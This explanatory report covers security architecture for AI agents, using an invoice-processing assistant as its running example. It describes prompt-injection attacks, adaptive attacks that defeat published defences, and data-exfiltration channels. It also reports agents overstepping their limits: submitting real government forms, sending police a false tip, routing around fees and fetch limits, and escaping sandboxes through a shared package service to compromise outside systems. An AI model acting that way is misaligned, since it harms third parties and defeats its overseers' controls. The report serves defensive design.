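# Choosing a security architecture for systems that contain AI agents

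## What does an architect decide when a system gains an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is any interface through which the agent reads or changes something, such as a mailbox, database, web browser, command line or payments service. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists coding agents, browsing agents and assistants that run code among the types now in use, and notes that "agent" has no settled definition.

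A security architecture is the set of decisions that limits what a system that contains an agent can do, even when part of the system fails. These decisions determine which data the agent can reach, whose authority it uses, where its code runs and which of its actions another component must check. Conventional software needs these decisions too, but an agent makes them harder because the model picks each step while the task is running, partly based on text that strangers may have written.

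An invoice assistant in a company's accounts department, for example, reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, looks up the matching purchase orders, replies to suppliers and can start payments. A junior clerk might hold all of these powers.

### From request to effect

The assistant has five parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The tools are the mailbox, the purchase-order database, outgoing mail and the payments service. Memory holds notes that outlast a single task, such as a note that a certain supplier bills quarterly. The execution environment is the machine or container where the harness and any code the agent writes run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not isolate the agent by itself. Isolation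 has to come from the execution environment and the controls around it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The same loop would drive the invoice assistant. When a clerk asks it to process the day's invoices, the harness assembles a prompt, which is a list of items: general instructions, a definition of each tool (its name, description and parameters), some facts about the environment and, last, the clerk's message. Each message has a role that signals how much weight its content should have. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model provider's server then turns the list into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates further tokens from that sequence.

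The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The request is only text, such as the name of the mailbox tool and a date, and the model cannot open the mailbox itself. The harness reads the request, runs the search and appends the emails to the prompt. It sends the longer prompt to the model, which may then return a request for a purchase order and, a few rounds later, a request to pay a specific amount to a specific account. The harness passes the payment request to the payments service, which moves the money. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the clerk instead of another tool call.

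Ordinary software can still refuse a model's request before the service acts on it, and much of the architect's work concerns this check. Bolin's account also contains two warnings for anyone designing it. First, each new prompt in a turn contains the whole previous one, so an email that the assistant read at the second step is still part of the input when it requests a payment at the tenth. Second, a control on one tool may not cover another. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for linking agents to outside data and software) have to enforce their own limits.

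### A case outside the rules

OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each handle an invoice workflow. All three handle an approved invoice in much the same way. They differ when the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. An employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and asks someone. A conventional program stops because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay.

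The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, so every component permits the payment. But signing a contract has legal consequences that nobody asked the agent to take on. The conventional program was safe here only because it contained no path that led to a renewal. An architect who replaces it with an agent removes that restriction, usually without noticing that it was one, and has to add an explicit one. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the given task and adding an approval step that the agent does not control.

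Agents do overstep in this way, even with no attacker present. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of case with its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a token or fee that guarded some data, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes two form submissions. In one evaluation, a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real government site and submitted the real form. In another case, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive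 content but did not mention forms.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, and a list of incidents cannot show how often such things happen. But the incidents do establish that a capable model with an ordinary task and a live connection will sometimes try to get around obstacles. Anthropic responded in part with an architectural change, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

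### Prompt injection

An attacker can also deliberately cause the agent to overstep. In a prompt injection, the model reads text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result. The invoice assistant is mainly exposed to indirect injection, because its users are the company's clerks but anyone can write to its mailbox.

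David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system gives a model each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction, and the candidate didn't need access to the recruiter's system.

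Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, where text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solve it by sending the command and the user's entry to the database engine separately, so the engine cannot interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens and only predicts what comes next. The roles that Bolin describes do not restore the separation, because they become part of the same stream. Developers can train a model to give some roles priority over others, but this is a learned tendency that no software outside the model enforces.

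David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, goes somewhat further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. Both are unproven expert judgements about how current models work.

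The position paper describes problems that would remain even with a perfect separation. Agents are useful partly because they act on instructions they come across, such as those in the documentation of an unfamiliar interface. A good assistant also follows some instructions from outsiders, such as a supplier's emailed request to include a reference number in the reply. False data can do damage without containing any instruction, for example when an agent accepts a forged invoice with the wrong account number as genuine.

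### Older principles for an untrusted component

If a model can go wrong with or without an attacker, the limits on it have to hold in both cases. The position paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and places enforcement outside it. This is meant to prevent prohibited actions whether they result from manipulation, error or objectives the developers did not intend. On this view, if a check blocks a forbidden payment before it executes, there is no security violation, no matter how badly the model reasoned.

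The vocabulary for this comes from the era of shared mainframes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, several of which carry over directly. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. The principle of fail-safe defaults means that access requires explicit permission, so anything nobody considered is denied. Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia case did the opposite by listing prohibitions, and the list omitted form submission.

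To apply these principles, an architect draws a trust boundary, a line across which the system must check data or requests because it trusts the two sides differently. A reference monitor at the boundary, outside the model, permits or refuses each requested action according to a policy. The policy is an explicit statement of which actions and data flows are allowed, and someone with the authority to set it has to write it. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a control from the US government's catalogue of security requirements, calls for a reference monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze and test.

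A system's trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The position paper includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, and leaves out the model and most tools. For the invoice assistant, suppose a gateway in front of the payments service checks every payee against the company's register of vendors. A bug in that gateway is then a security hole, whereas an attempt by the model to pay an unregistered payee is only a nuisance, because the gateway blocks it. The gateway must also withstand hostile requests from the model, just as an operating system's kernel must withstand requests from malicious programs.

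Complete mediation is hard to build. The position paper examines an incident at OpenAI in which agents were working on internal training and evaluation tasks with some model-level safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (environments that limit which files, processes and network destinations the code inside can reach) and had no direct route to the open internet, but they shared a service for fetching software packages. They used it to pass messages between sandboxes and send requests to the outside world, and went on to compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The restriction on direct connections did not block the indirect route through the package service, because nobody had treated that service as part of the boundary.

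Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. The app's developer knows what it is for and can request a fixed list of permissions. An agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change halfway through, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions changes too. The monitor also can't observe everything the policy depends on. A request to the payments gateway includes a vendor and an amount, but not whether the payment belongs to the task, which was the deciding question in the subscription case. Turning a plain-language task into an exact and correct policy remains an open research problem.

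### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

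Adding checks to the compiler would not have worked well. It could not refuse to write in other directories, since users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were also sensitive, and each new one would have required another change to the compiler. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company's permission, and could not specify which to use for a given write. The paper's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the destination file, so a user without one for the billing records cannot direct output there.

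The invoice assistant is in much the same position as the compiler because it holds the company's authority to pay and takes account numbers from outsiders. David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

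Capabilities still help. If the assistant can pay only through tokens that the vendor register issues for approved accounts, an account number in an email doesn't enable it to pay that account. But capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare, where the compiler's programmer could specify in code which token to use for each write. A model holding several tokens chooses among them each time, based on a prompt that includes the supplier's email.

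### The choices this leaves

An architect who adds the invoice assistant to a company's systems therefore has several decisions to make, and they depend on one another. For example, if the assistant can only draft payments for someone else to release, a hijacked plan does far less damage.

- Which powers should one agent combine? Reading mail from strangers, seeing confidential purchase orders and sending messages out are each reasonable alone. Together they give a hostile email a route to the company's data, and they enlarge the blast radius, the harm still possible after the enforced controls have done their work.
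- What may steer the plan? The text of an invoice might be free to influence which tools the assistant calls, or it might only fill in fields such as the amount and the due date.
- Whose authority does the assistant use when it pays: the clerk's, or that of an account of its own? David C passes on a simple rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, an assistant that has just read a supplier's email could not start a payment at all.
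- Who approves an action that the policy does not settle, and what does that person or second model get to see before deciding?
- Where does the agent's code run, and which files and network destinations can it reach from there, including through shared services?
- How far should the assistant trust its tools, its memory and other agents? The Frontier Model Forum points out that a tool's output goes straight into the model's context, so a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also inject instructions. A false note in memory can go on shaping decisions long after the email it came from has gone.

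## Why not rely on the model itself to resist attack?

Limits on an agent take engineering work and often make the agent less useful. If the model could reliably ignore a hostile email, the invoice assistant could keep access to its mailbox, purchase orders and payments tool with far fewer safeguards. Developers have made real progress towards such a model.

### The case for a robust model

A developer can train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which teaches it to give some message roles priority over others. Text that arrives through a tool ranks lowest, so the model should read an order in a supplier's email without obeying it. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks and trains the model to continue its original task despite them. The developer can also place a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model, in front of the agent to flag text that looks like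 an injection.

The main attraction of these methods is that nobody has to write a policy. A payments gateway can enforce only the rules that someone thought of, and it cannot check whether a payment belongs to the task. A well-trained model can use the whole conversation to judge a case nobody foresaw. The clerk does not have to approve each step, and every product built on the model benefits, including those whose builders know little about security.

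The measured results have also improved quickly. Anthropic tests how often attackers can hijack a browsing agent and publishes the rates in its system cards, which report the test results for each new model. According to VentureBeat, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, whose card dates from May 2026. For Claude Opus 5, two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 3.7%. These rates are for the models without Anthropic's added safeguards, which scan incoming text for injections and block dangerous actions before they run. With the safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

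Opus 5 also did well on an outside benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded in 0.2% of cases and a series of 15 in 2.0%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% of the 15-attempt series succeeded. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol's failure rate was about 0.05% for direct attacks written by an automated attacker and 3.77% for indirect ones, the kind the invoice assistant faces.

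Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Results also vary with the type of work. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent worked through a graphical interface. Robustness can also drop from one version to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A jailbreak, in which users themselves try to get a model past its rules, is a different attack from an indirect injection, but a company that relies on the model's resistance risks a similar regression with every upgrade.

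### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can score well simply because nobody wrote the test attacks with that defence in mind. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, turned such attacks on twelve defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four groups:

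- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO searches automatically for a protective wording.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that flag suspicious text.
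- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the same tool call appears again, it probably came from the text and not from the user.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored their effect on the defended system and revised the most promising ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier candidates while a second model graded them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the scores also updated the attacking model, so it got better at breaking that particular defence. A third attack used the target model's gradients to choose wording changes, and the team tried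 it only against RPO. More than 500 people also wrote injections by hand in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could see the agent's response.

Most of the twelve defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a published 2% to 96%. The original Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, but the new attack evaded detection in every case. Attacks also succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO.

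For the remaining defences, Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The rates below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
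| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The last column is evidence against the claim that model-level defences barely reduce an agent's usefulness. PIGuard resisted the search attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion, but it also stopped almost no attacks. The classifiers struggle because many successful injections look like ordinary office notes and don't openly try to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them also blocks a lot of legitimate mail.

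The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. On 29 scenarios that both the search attack and human contestants faced, the search attack broke 69%, while the contestants collectively broke all of them. Of the contestants who tried all 29, the best broke 75%.

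The study assumed attackers with a lot of computing power and tested whether a defence could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. Against the classifiers, the search attack also had access to the detector's confidence score. The human contestants had less information and did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent respond, which a criminal who emails invoices to a company usually cannot. The models are from 2025 and current ones are harder to fool, but the main finding is about testing and applies to newer models too. The Gray Swan benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 2.0% uses a fixed set of attacks, which cannot adjust to the model being tested. Anthropic also runs adaptive tests, which give better evidence of progress than a low score on a fixed set. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time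 against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

The researchers left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these defences were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit a narrower range of tasks, but the structure of the system protects the plan, so a cleverer injection doesn't help the attacker change it.

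### A public competition

More evidence comes from a three-week public competition on indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

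In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and gave no hint in its final answer that something had gone wrong. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The participant's text had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

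Every model sometimes failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2 failed in 4.8% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability explained little of the difference. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on a hard science test but had very different failure rates, so the developer's training methods probably matter more.

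The rule about concealment makes these rates too low for some purposes. If the invoice assistant pays a fraudster, the money is lost even if the assistant tells the clerk. Whether or not they concealed it, models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%. In other ways, the contest favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Most models also ran without their extended reasoning mode.

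In a test of whether attacks carry over from one model to another, 2,679 of the successful attacks were rerun against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL did. An attacker who finds a way past a strong model therefore has a good chance against weaker ones too. One family of 63 almost identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a company can't assume that two different models will fail independently, or count on much extra safety from running both.

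The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026 and a larger public bounty for attacks on the harnesses that companies use. Results from these harnesses should be more useful to an architect than results from a bare model.

### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

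1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 139th attempt. To keep the total risk over 200 attempts to 1%, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.005%, a hundred times lower.

Real attempts are not independent, so the probability of a breach can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose that half of all systems are immune to an attack and the other half fail 1% of the time. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts against a system picked at random now succeed with a probability of about 43%, because repeated attempts never succeed against an immune system. The measurements show this effect. On the graphical interface where Opus 4.6 failed 17.8% of single attempts, independence would make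 a breach by the 200th attempt practically certain, but VentureBeat reported a rate of 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the formula predicts about 3.0% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

An architect can't rely much on these results, because nobody knows in advance whether the invoice assistant is one of the resistant systems. An attacker who learns from each failure also does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as the attacker learns. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues typically needed only 13 queries when it succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company can also adapt, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, which limits *n*.

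Dependence also matters when many companies use the same model. If 200 of them each receive one injection with a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of breaches is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. With independent outcomes, there will rarely be more than four breaches. If all 200 systems react identically, there is a 99.5% chance of no breaches and a 0.5% chance that every company is breached at once. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases, but attacks that transfer so easily make a large simultaneous failure more plausible.

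### Injections on the open web

The total risk also depends on how many attacks an agent encounters. In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for prompt injections on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and then checked the results by hand.

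Most of the simple search's results were harmless, such as research papers and security articles that discuss prompt injection. A classifier in front of an agent also has to tell such text apart from real injections. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, instructions to keep AI systems off a site, and notes from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context. A small number tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Google found no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

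So an agent that browses ordinary websites probably doesn't meet skilled attacks very often for now. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the post gives no absolute numbers. The method would miss injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email. Someone who wants to defraud a particular company will write directly to its accounts department, so the invoice assistant may face a much higher rate of serious attempts than a browsing agent does. The study also didn't measure whether any agent obeyed the injections.

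### The model as an untrusted component

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as untrusted, whatever its test scores. It requires the security argument to hold even if someone swaps in a different model. A robust model still helps because it sends fewer bad requests to the reference monitor, but security must not depend on it alone. The paper supports this position with an analysis of eleven real attacks on agents and the research on adaptive attacks.

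*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also answers the objection that robust models are enough. It accepts that model-level defences can prevent many attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. But it argues that natural language is ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user has authorised may decide wrongly even without an attacker. A model's behaviour can also vary from run to run, and even a deterministic model can go wrong when an attacker changes the input slightly. Adding a second model as a guard does not remove the problem, because an attacker can optimise one part of an injection against each model and combine the parts.

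An explicit policy has some advantages over training. People can read it and explain a decision by pointing to a rule. They can check the software that enforces it against a specification. They can also tighten it safely, because removing actions from the permitted list never allows a new one, provided the enforcement stays the same. Retraining offers no such assurance, as the regression in GPT-6.2 shows. Tests can only sample a model's behaviour, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of its own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

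The first part of the reply is also a problem for the paper's own position, because an ambiguous task is just as hard to turn into a correct policy. Outside controls can fail too, as they did with OpenAI's package service, though the paper treats that failure as a gap to close, not as proof that containment cannot work.

The competition's email scenario shows where a robust model is still necessary. An assistant that sorts mail must be able to mark messages as read, so a simple policy on tools would permit the harmful action. Recognising that this message should stay unread requires understanding both the email's contents and the purpose of the task. The model is the obvious candidate to make that judgement, and an improvement from 8.5% to 0.5% prevents a lot of harm there.

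A payment to an unknown account is different because the company can write an exact rule against it. If the gateway checks every payee against the vendor register and works correctly, every attempt to pay an unregistered account will fail, however many there are and whatever the model's failure rate. It makes sense to enforce such a rule outside the model and to rely on the model's judgement only where the company could tolerate an occasional failure. The hard cases are actions that could do serious damage but that no simple rule covers, such as a reply to a supplier that quotes confidential purchase orders. In that case, the architect can still ask whether the agent that reads the supplier's email needs to see the orders.

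## Which powers should one agent hold at the same time?

A supplier's email can make the invoice assistant leak purchase orders only if the assistant can read the email, look up the orders and send something outside the company. Taking away any one of these powers stops the leak, however badly the model behaves. An architect can therefore remove a lot of risk by deciding which powers one agent can hold at the same time, before writing any detailed policy.

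### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and a way to communicate externally. A single tool can provide all three. For example, a GitHub connector could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

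The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A version of the invoice assistant that reads suppliers' emails and starts payments but sees no private data would pass Willison's test, yet a hostile email could still make it pay a fraudster.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the three capabilities. It lists these properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
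- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties within a session (the period in which it keeps the same context). The payment-only assistant has all three, because a payments service is a sensitive system and a payment changes state. The rule also draws on browser security. Under a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

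Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

| Agent | Keeps | How Meta restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A, B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A, C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
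| Internal coding agent | B, C | A filter admits only content by trusted authors, and people review anything it wrongly blocks |

All of these agents keep the third property in a restricted form. The travel assistant, for example, still makes bookings, but only after someone agrees. Whether a design satisfies the rule therefore depends on how well the restriction works.

### Harm from only two properties

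Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

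The reply works for the payments service but doesn't cover harm to other people. Claude's false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police required only a public web form. The rule would allow a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, and an injection could make it submit a similar false tip. An architect who gives an agent only A and C should therefore ask who else the agent's actions could harm.

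The other pairs have gaps too. An agent with A and B that only reports to a clerk can still give false information, such as a claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the clerk may act on it. An agent with B and C can overstep even without an attacker, as in the case of the document-signing subscription. Meta says the rule does not cover misinformation or agent mistakes, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is good at identifying dangerous designs, but a design that passes it needs further checks.

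### Channels that carry data out

External communication sounds like the easiest property to remove. But Willison describes the possible channels as almost limitless, since a tool can leak data by calling a web service, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison (2026) describes three products whose makers had restricted outgoing traffic and missed a channel:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only a list of approved domains. One was Anthropic's own, where an attacker could also have an account and receive files. The check covered the destination but not the account.
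- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, which seems harmless. When the user opened such a message, it could load images from outside servers, and those requests could carry data.
- Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses supplied by the user or a search, and also links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the sequence of links that Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

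In the third case, Claude didn't need to write anything to the attacker. A choice among *k* options that an outsider can observe carries up to log₂ *k* bits. Choosing one of 26 links can therefore convey about 4.7 bits, enough for a letter of the alphabet. An architect who cannot close a channel can still limit how much it carries by reducing the number of options. If the invoice assistant can send suppliers only one of four fixed replies, each reply leaks at most two bits, apart from what its timing reveals.

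Closing the channels through which data can leave makes a system less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits outgoing requests from the company's products and disables or restricts some features. Injections can still reach the model and distort its answers, but they have fewer ways to get data out. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making a system far less useful. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who recommends the setting only for people at elevated risk.

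### Tasks that need all three

Many useful agents need every property on Meta's list. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents in companies often have the whole trifecta. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that banning the full combination may suit higher-risk uses, but warns that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or another reliable check supervises it. Human approval suits the invoice assistant if a clerk approves a few large payments a day. It suits a background process much less well, where Meta acknowledges it may be disruptive or ineffective. Users may also confirm a warning without reading it.

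Another option is to divide the task into phases and run each in a fresh session. An agent might read suppliers' emails in one session and prepare payments in another, without the emails in its context. Meta also permits a one-way switch within a session. An agent can start with A and C to research something on the internet, then gain access to internal systems after its ability to communicate is turned off.

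The order matters because everything the agent has read stays in its prompt. If it has already read a hostile email or the prices in the order database, disconnecting the mailbox or the database doesn't remove that information, and the agent needs a fresh context. The harness can, however, withdraw the tools for sending or paying at any time.

A fresh session also helps only if nothing harmful carries over from the previous one. The Frontier Model Forum points out that persistent memory can carry a compromised state from one task to the next. A summary file can do the same. The architect therefore has to control what passes between sessions as carefully as what enters the first one.

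Some recent evidence suggests that a well-defended agent could safely have all three properties. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode", where automated checks replace most of the user's approvals. None of 720 attempts in 72 scenarios succeeded, according to Willison. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that it could stop a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package, because installing packages is a normal part of the job. The result is a good reason to use such checks, but a weaker one for giving an agent powers it doesn't need.

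### From input to effect

The Rule of Two treats a £50 payment and a £500,000 payment alike. OpenAI's enterprise guide adds three concepts that help an architect judge how much is at stake:

- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can read, do or contact.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that the enforced controls still leave possible.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or system independent of it has to decide again.

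If the invoice assistant can make 40 payments of up to £5,000 each before a clerk has to approve anything, its maximum completed effect is £200,000. If the payments service enforced a daily limit of £20,000, and someone had to decide whether payments continue the next day, the maximum would fall to £20,000. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar limit in customer service, where ordinary software caps refunds because some customers will mislead the staff.

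Requiring approval for an agent's final action doesn't remove every risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies that someone must approve. The approval limits what the agent can send in those replies, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another channel it is allowed to use.

To find such channels, the architect lists the inputs an attacker could influence and the actions that could do serious harm, then traces every path between them, including paths through files, memory and other tools. For each path, the architect identifies an independent boundary, which is one that would still hold if the attacker chose every word the model produced. A payee check in the payments gateway is independent in this sense, but an instruction in the prompt is not. If a path has no independent boundary, the architect has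 to add one or remove a power.

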